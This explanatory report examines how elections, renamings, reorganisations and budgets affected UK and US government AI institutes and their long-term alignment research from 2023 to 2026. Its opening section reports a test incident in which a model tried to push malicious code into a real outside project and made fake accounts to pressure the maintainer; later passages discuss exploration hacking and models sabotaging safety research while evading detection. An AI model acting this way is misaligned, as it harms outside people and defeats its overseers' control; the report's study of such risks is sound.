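# Political continuity and long-term alignment research in government

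## Alignment research in government and the political events that can interrupt it

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. Until 2023, companies, universities and charities did almost all of it. Since then a few governments, led by Britain's, have hired alignment researchers or funded researchers elsewhere. Some of this work is organised into long-horizon programmes, which should yield their main result only after three or more years of connected work. Britain and the United States rarely go three years without a change of minister, budget or department.

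### Alignment research and evaluation

Alignment researchers want to prevent incidents like one in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5, a model from the US company Anthropic. The model tried to get malicious code into a real software project outside the test, and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. No one was harmed. AISI (2026) later investigated what part alignment had played, and defined alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including within the limits people set for it.

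Most of the public work of government AI bodies is instead evaluation, which means testing an existing AI system for dangerous abilities or behaviour. In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take people 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. In a test like this, the testers have a definite question and get their answer when the runs finish.

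Testing a model before its release can be quick. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to collect the testing periods that developers and testers had published. AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks on OpenAI's GPT-5. These periods may not be typical, because many evaluations have no published duration. They also leave out preparation, and AISI has been building its cyber tests since 2023. An evaluation team can therefore lose work to an interruption too, but it can deliver a useful result within weeks of getting a model.

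Debate, a proposed method for training AI systems to be honest, has moved on a different timescale. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a human judges the argument, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a system can expose an error which the judge would have missed alone. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018. Seven years later Irving was at AISI, and Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on it:

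- training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play;
- at that point, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases;
- the error rate stays under a set limit while people use the system, because training continues;
- mistakes at that rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in the place where the system works.

Nobody can yet show all of this. One obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. Another, which researchers described in 2020, is the obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find with any realistic amount of computing. In 2025 Buhl and colleagues believed a new form of debate would avoid this second problem, but only under a further mathematical assumption. They did not think anyone could yet make a strong case for a system's safety in this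 way.

Even a complete theory would need experiments. The open questions in AISI's *Our Research Agenda* include whether debate measurably improves performance and whether obfuscated arguments occur in practice as the theory predicts. The theoretical and experimental work are connected because researchers use the theory to choose which experiments to run, and use the results to test the theory.

Seven years passed, but a larger or steadier effort might have needed less time. For most of that period, the work took place outside government. In an April 2025 talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau described AISI's alignment team as new. The British government took up a line of research that others had begun, and it has not yet shown that it can complete one.

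The two kinds of work also overlap, since researchers can test a model for misaligned behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. They found none, but conceded that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident of escaping detection. More tests of the same type seem unlikely to settle that doubt, which is one reason to want the slower research as well.

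### AI institutes

In this report, an AI institute is a government body set up since 2023 to test advanced AI or research its safety. Britain created the first, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. The United States followed with an institute inside the Department of Commerce, and Canada and Australia now have one too. Most began by executive decision, without a dedicated law. A minister or an administration announced the body, placed it in an existing department and paid for it from that department's budget. The EU's AI Office is a partial exception because the AI Act gives it legal duties.

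Starting this way is fast. AISI recruited more than 100 technical staff in a structure that it compares to a startup. But a minister can change such a body as easily as a predecessor created it. Britain's technology secretary renamed the UK institute in a speech in February 2025. Ten days later, he wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and that he had instructed it to take a leading role in testing models from any source (Kyle, 2025). These changes did not need a vote in Parliament because there was no act to amend.

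### The events that can interrupt a programme

The two countries differ considerably in which interruptions follow a fixed calendar and which a single office-holder can cause at will.

| Event | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Election | At least every five years, on a date the prime minister chooses | President every four years; the House and a third of the Senate every two |
| New head of government between elections | Three times between September 2022 and July 2026 | Rare; last in 1974 |
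| New minister or politically appointed head | Commonly after about two years | Commonly after two to three years, and almost always with a new president |
| Renaming | At any time; the UK institute once since 2023 | At any time; the US institute twice since 2023 |
| Reorganisation | At the prime minister's decision; departments opened or closed in 2016, 2020, 2023 and 2026 | A new department needs an act of Congress, the last in 2002; smaller moves can happen at any time |
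| Budget | Spending reviews in 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2025; Parliament votes the money yearly | Congress votes the money yearly |

Political turnover, meaning a change of government, head of government, minister or politically appointed director, happens more often than the electoral calendar suggests. Britain had three prime ministers during the UK institute's first three years but held only one general election. Directors can leave even sooner. The US administration hired a director for its institute in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, left in July, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The head of the parent institute has since also served as acting director.

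Reorganisation, known in Britain as a machinery-of-government change, means moving a body to another department, merging it, or abolishing the department above it. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the three-year-old Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and put the UK institute under a new office at the centre of government. For *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) spoke to a consultant who no longer expected to get any work done before September or October. Another consultant expected people in technology policy to need three times as many contacts as before. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) describes pressure on ministers that same week to clarify funding for AI and science.

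People who work on policy made these forecasts in the first days. A political change may hardly affect a researcher who is proving a theorem, but one who needs a contract signed or a post approved may wait for months.

An American president cannot abolish a department without Congress, which let the president's general power to reorganise departments lapse in 1984. This limit protects large structures better than small ones. By November 2026, officials of the US institute had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the institute was still formally part of the Department of Commerce, according to two former officials cited in a story carried by ABC News.

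Funding is the most regular source of interruption. In the United States, Congress funds programmes in two steps. An authorisation is a law that sets up or continues a programme and permits Congress to fund it, often up to a stated sum. An appropriation provides the money, and Congress makes a new one for each financial year, which starts on 1 October. A law authorising $50 million a year for five years would give an agency nothing to spend until Congress also appropriated the money, and Congress could appropriate less, or none. Congress also often funds programmes whose authorisation has expired.

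A three-year US government project needs at least three appropriations, and four if it starts partway through a financial year. From 1997 to 2025, Congress never finished all its regular spending bills on time. It usually passes a temporary measure that continues spending at the previous year's rate and bars most new projects. If Congress does not pass one, much of the government closes.

The British Treasury usually settles departments' budgets for several years in a spending review, though the 2019 and 2020 reviews each covered only one. A multi-year settlement helps a research manager plan further ahead, but it is less certain than it seems. A later government can reopen it, and a department can move money between its own programmes without waiting for the next review. A body with no budget line in law depends on its department's choices.

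### What survives an interruption

Whether an institute has "survived" depends on what one counts, because the organisation, its name, its mandate, its staff and a given research programme can each continue or end independently of the others.

An institute's name is the easiest thing to change and often matters least. When the US institute dropped "safety" from its title in June 2025, MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcoming the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". The group campaigns for that mission, so it had reason to stress continuity. Still, the British case is another reason not to read too much into a title, since the UK institute replaced "safety" with "security" when its alignment team was new.

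A mandate is the set of tasks that a government gives to a body. The government can narrow or widen it without renaming the body, and can change one area of it without changing another. In his letter, Kyle excluded bias from the UK institute's work but raised the possibility of risks from the models themselves, which left room for alignment research.

Programmes can lapse even when everything around them stays in place. In 2025 AISI and a group of other governments, companies and charities launched a fund for outside researchers. AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the fund's first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. An earlier version of AISI's *Our priority research areas*, on the fund's website, said that applications would probably reopen in summer 2026. AISI later changed this to say that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to make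 other academic grants. The lapse affects new projects, while existing grants may well run their course, and nothing in the notice points to a political cause. But a researcher who had planned the second stage of a project around a second round would have lost that stage, even though the institute itself was doing well.

The US institute still exists, with a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. But it has stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 members of Congress began to ask why.

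Staff are the hardest of the five to replace, because much of what a research team knows, such as which approaches failed and why, is not written down. They can leave for a company, or a government can reassign them. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration planned to transfer three senior officials from the US institute, by then named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In Britain, Jade Leung stayed at the institute while also becoming security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). If an organization closes but its team moves together to a university and keeps its funding, the research may lose only a few months.

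Both countries still had an institute in December 2026, but for a long-term programme it matters more whether the same line of work still has its staff and funding.

### Four views of what governments should do

One view is that governments should do only evaluation themselves and pay universities, charities and companies to run long research programmes, because those organisations do not face elections.

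Supporters of insulation think government can do long-term alignment research if rules make it harder for current politicians to change the public body responsible. These rules might write a body created by executive decision into legislation (codification), fund it for several years at a time, or give its directors fixed terms. They might also make it an arm's-length body, which the government funds but a minister does not directly manage.

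A rival view is that political usefulness protects a programme better than insulation does, because ministers defend what they need. The dispute over CAISSI is partly about whether this is true. Critics fear that its closeness to the White House could lead officials to alter or mute its findings, while others expect that closeness to bring prominence and perhaps more funding.

Finally, some think AI is moving too fast for long continuity to matter, because a five-year plan will be out of date before it ends or because AI systems will do the research themselves. Buhl and colleagues disagree with the second reason, arguing that even if developers rely mainly on AI to do alignment research, people will need a better understanding of alignment to judge the solutions it produces.

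## The UK institute from 2023 to 2026

Britain has the longest record for testing these views. Between November 2023 and December 2026, AISI worked for three prime ministers from two parties, changed its name, and moved when the prime minister abolished its department. Its alignment team formed around the time of the renaming, so it has been through one change of prime minister and no general election.

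### From taskforce to institute

AISI grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in April 2023 with £100 million. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a meeting in Downing Street that year. Sunak recalled the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair in June. The taskforce was renamed in September, and in November Sunak announced that it would become the AI Safety Institute.

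Sunak's government also made an unusually long-term promise to keep the institute's annual funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade. The money depended on the institute showing that it still needed it and on approval in later spending reviews, so the promise did not bind any later government.

### The 2024 change of government

Labour won the July 2024 general election. Keir Starmer replaced Sunak, and Peter Kyle replaced Michelle Donelan as technology secretary. The new government kept the institute and its chair. Irving, who had joined from Google DeepMind a few months earlier, also stayed. Six months after the election, TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) described researchers looking for current and future dangers in AI models, the job Sunak had given them.

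Ministers made a choice to keep the institute. Within weeks of taking office, they cancelled another of their predecessors' projects, a plan for a national supercomputer. But the election was a fairly mild test for AISI, because Labour had campaigned for stricter AI regulation than the Conservatives and had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. The next prime minister, Andy Burnham, came from Starmer's own party. AISI has never faced a government that came to power wanting less of its work.

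Labour's promised rules could have strengthened the institute's position, and ministers also talked of making it an arm's-length body. More than two years later, that position had changed little. Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (November 2026) that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on the goodwill of the leading developers.

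### From safety to security

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, "security" would better reflect a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. It was dropping bias and freedom of speech, but Kyle told the select committee that other programmes in his department were dealing with them, including one that supports the development of ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems.

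Critics saw the change as a retreat. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. He warned that the government might not address a range of harms it had promised to tackle through AISI, and he could not tell whether anyone else would. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics in AI development.

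Kyle defended the new name by saying that the institute's work would not change. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) went further and said that the name better reflected priorities the team had always had. Hogarth also said that the focus had been on security from the start.

The critics have the stronger case on the mandate. When Sunak described the institute in 2023, he said it would explore all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation to the most extreme. Kyle removed part of that remit. His defence is more plausible on the research itself, because an institute can do little work on a subject within its remit. AISI also continued to study some of the social effects of AI. Its posts for April 2026 include a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear. According to CEPA, a think tank, the Ada Lovelace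 Institute later described AISI's work as "world-leading". This praise is compatible with its earlier objection, since an institute can do excellent work within a remit that is too narrow.

The renaming could have been more serious for alignment research. The government's announcement of 14 February is about people who misuse AI and does not mention that a model itself might become the threat, so someone who read nothing else could reasonably have concluded that AISI was giving up on that problem. But Kyle's letter and his statement to Parliament, both ten days later, left room for alignment research. Both cite the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the statement adds that the institute will be critical to dealing with such risks.

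### The alignment team and its fund

In May 2025, three months after the renaming, AISI's alignment team published a research agenda. Benjamin Hilton led the team, and Irving was the most senior scientist involved. The team planned to set out what a developer would have to show before anyone could trust a highly capable system, divide this into smaller problems, and persuade researchers elsewhere to work on them. The debate paper that Buhl and colleagues published that month was an early example of this work.

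"Security" was a broad enough label to cover a theoretical programme on the honesty of AI systems. This does not show that the renaming helped, since the institute had presumably been planning the team for some time, and the team might have grown faster under the old name.

The plan also helps if politics interrupts the work. A team that doesn't share its research problems can lose years of progress when it breaks up. If it has published them in a form outsiders can use, a university group can continue working on at least some of them.

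The Alignment Project, the fund for outside researchers, grew from this approach. AISI and its partners launched it with £15 million in July 2025, while Kyle was technology secretary. The partners included Canada's AI institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, and Amazon's cloud computing business, which offered computing time. The fund continued to grow after Liz Kendall replaced Kyle that September. By February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, and the fund had reached £27 million.

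With more than 60 projects in the first round, the average grant is around £450,000. On the rough assumption that a researcher costs £100,000 a year including overheads, that pays two people for a little over two years, which is long enough to prove a theorem or run a set of experiments. A research programme as long as the one on debate would need several grants in a row.

Having many funders gives the project some protection from British politics, because UK ministers do not control the money from Canada, the charities or the companies. But several of the contributing companies also develop the models that AISI tests, and they could lose interest or prefer research that suits them.

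AISI will probably not hold a second grant round in 2026, which is the most direct setback for alignment research it has announced. The first round was less exposed because a government can more easily postpone a competition it has not opened than cancel a grant it has awarded.

Alignment work at the AI Security Institute continued under Kendall. Irving co-wrote the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. In April 2026 the institute posted an update on how it tests whether models would sabotage safety research. Publications are an imperfect guide to a programme's state, though, because papers can keep appearing for months after a team has shrunk or moved to other work.

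### The institute's money

By 2025, AISI's budget was about £66 million a year. In September 2026, a Cabinet Office spokesperson called AISI the best-funded institute of its kind in the world, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

The spending review of June 2025 set departments' day-to-day budgets until March 2029. On paper, this gave AISI's parent department almost four years of certainty, but the department lasted only 13 more months. A function's budget normally moves with it, so the institute did not have to start again. But the managers who had agreed its share of the settlement were no longer in charge of it.

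The next increase came within months of the move. On 23 October 2026, the government announced that the coming budget would give AISI an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The article does not give the number of years the money has to cover. It would almost triple the institute's budget if spent in a single year, but would add a little under half each year if spread over four.

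In its statement, the government gave security reasons, such as making infrastructure, public services and businesses resilient to "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". The same package included £100 million for a laboratory to detect and track biological threats, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also gave cyber-attacks and biological risks as examples. Alignment may fall under "emerging" threats, and the announcement came after several incidents in which models had caused trouble during testing. Even so, the alignment team's share of the money probably depends on AISI's directors. They could use a larger budget to expand long-term research, or put most of it into faster testing if ministers are asking for that.

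### The abolition of the science department

Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. Shortly beforehand, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team were not ignoring AI but did not see it as a priority in itself. Ball lists Burnham's main concerns as the cost of living, devolution to the regions, and social care.

He was also willing to end inherited projects. In his first week he scrapped a digital identity scheme that Starmer's government had been introducing and redirected its funding to a tax cut on electricity bills. AISI kept its name and published remit that week. In the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the official account of the reorganisation, a single sentence transfers the institute to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. It does not mention alignment or any other part of the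 institute's research.

The rest of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology went in several directions. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, described the division of its work:

| Where it went | Responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which includes core parts of the Cabinet Office | AISI; the use of AI in the civil service; an AI Taskforce for overall strategy |
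| Business department | AI growth, investment and infrastructure; semiconductors; quantum technology; robotics |
| Culture department | Cyber security; digital government; broadband; oversight of the technology sector |
| Prime minister's office and Treasury jointly | The AI Economics Institute |

As a result, the team testing whether AI can carry out cyber-attacks now belongs to a different department from the officials responsible for cyber security policy. The Royal Statistical Society raised a similar worry about the link between AI policy and data policy.

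In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Dunlop argued that the change was a mistake. Reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new computer systems, pay alignment and lost productivity, and the science department had only just recovered from the disruption of being created. Most of its functions went back to roughly where they had been before 2023. She wrote that if Burnham doubted the department could work effectively, he should have backed it.

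The old arrangement also had drawbacks. Ball quotes Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the same think tank, who listed low morale, "perpetual restructuring" and slow progress among the department's problems. Keeping AISI where it was might not have spared its researchers from disruption.

Some of the predicted disruption occurred. On 11 September, nearly two months after the announcement, Koopman reported that ministers had still not decided where to put a "small number of policy areas", and that some staff did not know where they would work. AISI had known its destination since July, so it was probably less affected. In the same week, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that it had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for confirmation. The reorganisation may have caused the delay, but it was also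 summer and AISI was dealing with the Mythos 5 incident.

None of these accounts mentions a delayed experiment or a cancelled grant. That is mildly reassuring, but journalists and parliamentary committees look at departments and ministers, and might easily miss a three-month delay to a project because nobody could approve a contract.

The institute had three directors in less than three years. Oliver Ilott was the first. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, later ran it as interim director, according to the AI Security Institute. By September 2026 the director was de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI when the institute began.

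Jade Leung's departure from her full-time jobs may matter more. She had been both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, and the Cabinet Office credits her with helping to build AISI's technical research and programme of work. At the end of September she gave up both posts because of personal circumstances, became vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. She is still available to advise, but someone else now has to run the technical work day to day.

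### Whether the move raised the institute's standing

AISI arguably gained from the reorganisation. It now sits close to the prime minister, in an office he created to deliver his main priorities. It also kept its minister, Narayan, who was already speaking for the government on AISI's work in December 2025 (CIR Magazine, *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*). Burnham promoted him to attend Cabinet.

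Both sides of the argument cite the Government Digital Service, a team set up in 2011 to improve public services online. Ball attributes its early success to the power of the Cabinet Office, which let it overrule reluctant departments. Dunlop points out that it still struggled to transform government from there. The comparison is of limited use for AISI, which needs cooperation from AI companies more than it needs to overrule other departments. However, a company may well take a request more seriously if it comes from the prime minister's own office.

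However, AISI already had a direct connection to the prime minister. It began in Downing Street under Sunak, and under Starmer its chief technology officer also advised him. The move replaced a connection that depended largely on one person with one that depends on the structure of government. The new connection should last longer, although Burnham's successor could change the structure as easily as he did.

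It also does not settle the problem of access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI's way of working, which depends on seeing the most advanced models before release, has come under threat. The threat comes from governments as well as companies. According to Manthorpe, the US administration's decision to cut off access to Fable, an Anthropic model, alarmed AI specialists in other countries. In September the chair of the Commons science committee asked Narayan whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Losing access would hurt evaluation first. Alignment theorists can work without the newest model, but they would find it harder to test whether their ideas hold for the systems that matter most.

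AISI had almost no formal protection, so its usefulness seems to be the better explanation for its survival, which fits the view that ministers defend what they need. In April 2026 its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview drew attention abroad, and Kendall told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Three months later, a new prime minister was deciding what to keep. But AISI was useful to ministers because of its evaluations, so the alignment team may owe much of its security to colleagues who test models.

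### The letter of November 2026

By the autumn, Burnham's attitude had changed. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a dangerous tipping point and that it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown in importance since July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). An AI-assisted cyber-attack had just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham also relied on a four-page letter from AISI, which he had asked the institute to publish.

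De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as the institute's director and director of research. AISI's web page for the letter still described the institute as part of the abolished department. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes their main conclusion. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Companies were using AI to build their next models, and there was evidence that this was speeding up development.

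The directors told the prime minister that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. As heads of a public body, they have an interest in presenting its subject as urgent, but their judgement agrees with the conclusion Buhl and colleagues had reached in 2025 about debate.

A long research programme might struggle to keep up with AI progress, judging by the institute's figures on cyber-attacks. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that AISI had found the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Over a three-year project, the length of those tasks would grow about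 23-fold if it doubled every eight months, and almost 150-fold if it doubled every five. These figures are not forecasts, and progress on cyber tasks may not match progress elsewhere. But researchers who start a three-year project now should expect AI systems to be far more capable by the time they finish.

This could be a reason to give up on long projects or to start them sooner, and the letter gives some support to the latter. De Zoete and Burnikell warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once the acceleration was under way. A government that waited for such evidence before funding research would have very little time left to carry it out.

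Burnham responded mainly with diplomacy and coordination. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. One of his proposed principles is close to a definition of alignment: AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Self reports no new funding for alignment research alongside this principle. For now, the institute has a prime minister who shares its aim and a budget increase that he justified on other grounds.

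The prime minister changed his position in about four months, without an election. It could change back just as quickly under another prime minister, or in a year when AI drew less attention.

### The events compared

The table shows what happened around the time of each main event to the five things that can continue or end separately. The event did not necessarily cause what happened.

| Event | Organisation | Name | Mandate | Staff | Alignment research |
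|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taskforce becomes an institute, November 2023 | Continued in a new form | New | Broad, from bias to extreme risks | Hogarth stayed as chair | No dedicated team yet |
| Labour replaces the Conservatives, July 2024 | Continued | Same | Same at first | Hogarth and Irving stayed | No dedicated team yet |
| Kyle renames the institute, February 2025 | Continued | New | Lost bias and free speech; gained criminal misuse; still covered risks from models themselves | Hogarth and Irving stayed | New team published its agenda in May; fund opened in July |
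| Kendall replaces Kyle, September 2025 | Continued | Same | No announced change | Leung and Irving stayed | Fund grew from £15 million to £27 million; sabotage tests continued |
| Burnham replaces Starmer and abolishes the science department, July 2026 | Continued, in the Cabinet Office | Same | No announced change | Leung gave up her full-time posts in September | First-round grants in place; second round unlikely in 2026 |

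## The US institute from 2023 to 2026

The United States announced its institute in the same month as Britain and, like Britain, without a dedicated law. In January 2025 a party that had promised to undo the policy behind the US institute took power, a change that AISI has so far not faced. The US institute still tests models, but it lost two directors between April and July 2026, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its results.

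### The original plan

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that gave the Department of Commerce many tasks on AI. The department created the AI Safety Institute the following month to support that work, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency best known for its work on measurement. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House adviser, became director in February 2024.

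NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists the three goals of the institute's May 2024 plan: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread good practice, and to support other organisations working on the subject. Most of the problems the institute hoped to solve concerned evaluation, such as the lack of standard measures for the most advanced models and the poor state of testing methods. The science goal also included research on technical safeguards and on ways to detect AI-generated content. The institute did not announce a long-horizon alignment programme like the one AISI's team began a year later.

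It did have someone who could have led one, Paul Christiano. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named him head of AI safety in the original leadership team. Christiano had run alignment research at OpenAI, and in 2018 he, Irving and a third researcher proposed debate as a training method. So by the spring of 2024, each country's institute employed someone who had helped start the same long line of research. Irving later got a team and a fund for outside researchers, while Christiano's job was to design and run tests of advanced models for abilities that matter to national security, and to advise on reducing the risks.

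That difference goes back to Biden's presidency, so a change of government did not cause it. But AISI had no alignment team in 2024 either, so the US institute might still have formed one in 2025 if Harris had won the election.

### The change of president

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation removed the presidential instructions that the institute was there to carry out, but it did not close the institute, which belonged to the Commerce Department and had money from Congress.

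Kelly left in February. That month, the US delegation to an international AI summit in Paris included no one from the institute, and NIST staff were expecting mass dismissals of probationary employees. In the US government, these are usually recent hires, who have little job protection, and the institute had many of them because it was barely a year old.

In March, NIST sent the institute's outside research partners a new agreement that dropped references to AI safety and fairness and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias". In June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new mission. In a statement quoted by MacKenzie, the department described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable" risks such as cyber-attacks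 and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to compare American models with foreign ones and look for hidden weaknesses in models from rival countries.

MacKenzie's organisation welcomed this as the old mission under a new name, while Stanciuc called the change "more than cosmetic" and saw a shift from safety towards standards and innovation. The first reading better fits the institute's evaluation work. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that many expected the institute to turn from safety to speeding up AI, but that it kept testing models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

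Stanciuc's reading fits the rest of the research better. Much alignment research concerns failures that nobody has yet demonstrated, such as a model that behaves well until it is capable enough to escape detection. A mandate limited to demonstrable risks leaves the institute little room for this research, although it could still study misbehaviour that had already appeared in tests.

A month later, in July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan returned some attention to alignment. It recommended a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (preventing harm even from a misaligned model) and robustness against attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military research, would lead the programme with CAISI's help. But the Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, points out that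 the plan's recommendations do not bind any agency. IFP also estimated that CAISI, which had about $15 million, could not afford to work with DARPA even on $26 million a year, but could contribute a small team with $84 million.

So the administration allowed this kind of research and named CAISI as a partner in it, but left CAISI without the money to do much of it.

### Two directors in four months

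In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the institute. He was in charge for a few days. At OpenAI he had led a study of whether a weaker AI system can supervise the training of a stronger one, as an analogy for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

The accounts of Burns's removal differ more in tone than in substance. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House stepped in after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted when it realised Burns had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder version, in which the department selected Chris Fall while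 Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. All three accounts could be true, since the department may have looked for someone else because the White House objected.

The administration was then in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which it had designated a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The dispute had nothing to do with Burns's work. A handful of companies employ a large share of the world's alignment researchers, so a government that rules out people because of a former employer will have trouble finding a qualified director.

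Fall resigned on 20 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a Commerce official who said that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. It had not done so by early November. Arvind Raman has run the institute as acting director since Fall left, while also directing NIST, a job he started on 30 June.

If Fall's appointment was temporary from the start, his departure is less alarming than it looked. It would also mean the department planned for a caretaker to run the institute while the government decided how to respond to Mythos. A temporary head can keep tests running but is poorly placed to start research that needs three years of support.

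### The end of published test results

At the start of May 2026 the institute seemed to be growing in importance. On 1 May it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 5 May NIST (2026) announced new testing agreements with AI companies, which allowed tests in classified settings. Developers often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could assess the models' capabilities. Specialists from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the institute convenes.

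Later that month the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to give the government access to their most capable AI models up to 30 days before wider release. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect, though its internal tests would continue. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report and names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. Some people in the administration objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

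The order's terms show the overlap. According to a letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026), the order told three other bodies, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber-attacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

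There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because attackers may learn from a detailed public report which model can help with an attack and how to use it. Budd accepted the security concerns, but asked the White House to let the institute publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the institute's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had warned American businesses away from them. The pause covered the model reports in general and was still in force five months later. A partial ban could have protected the sensitive material while allowing reports like those on DeepSeek.

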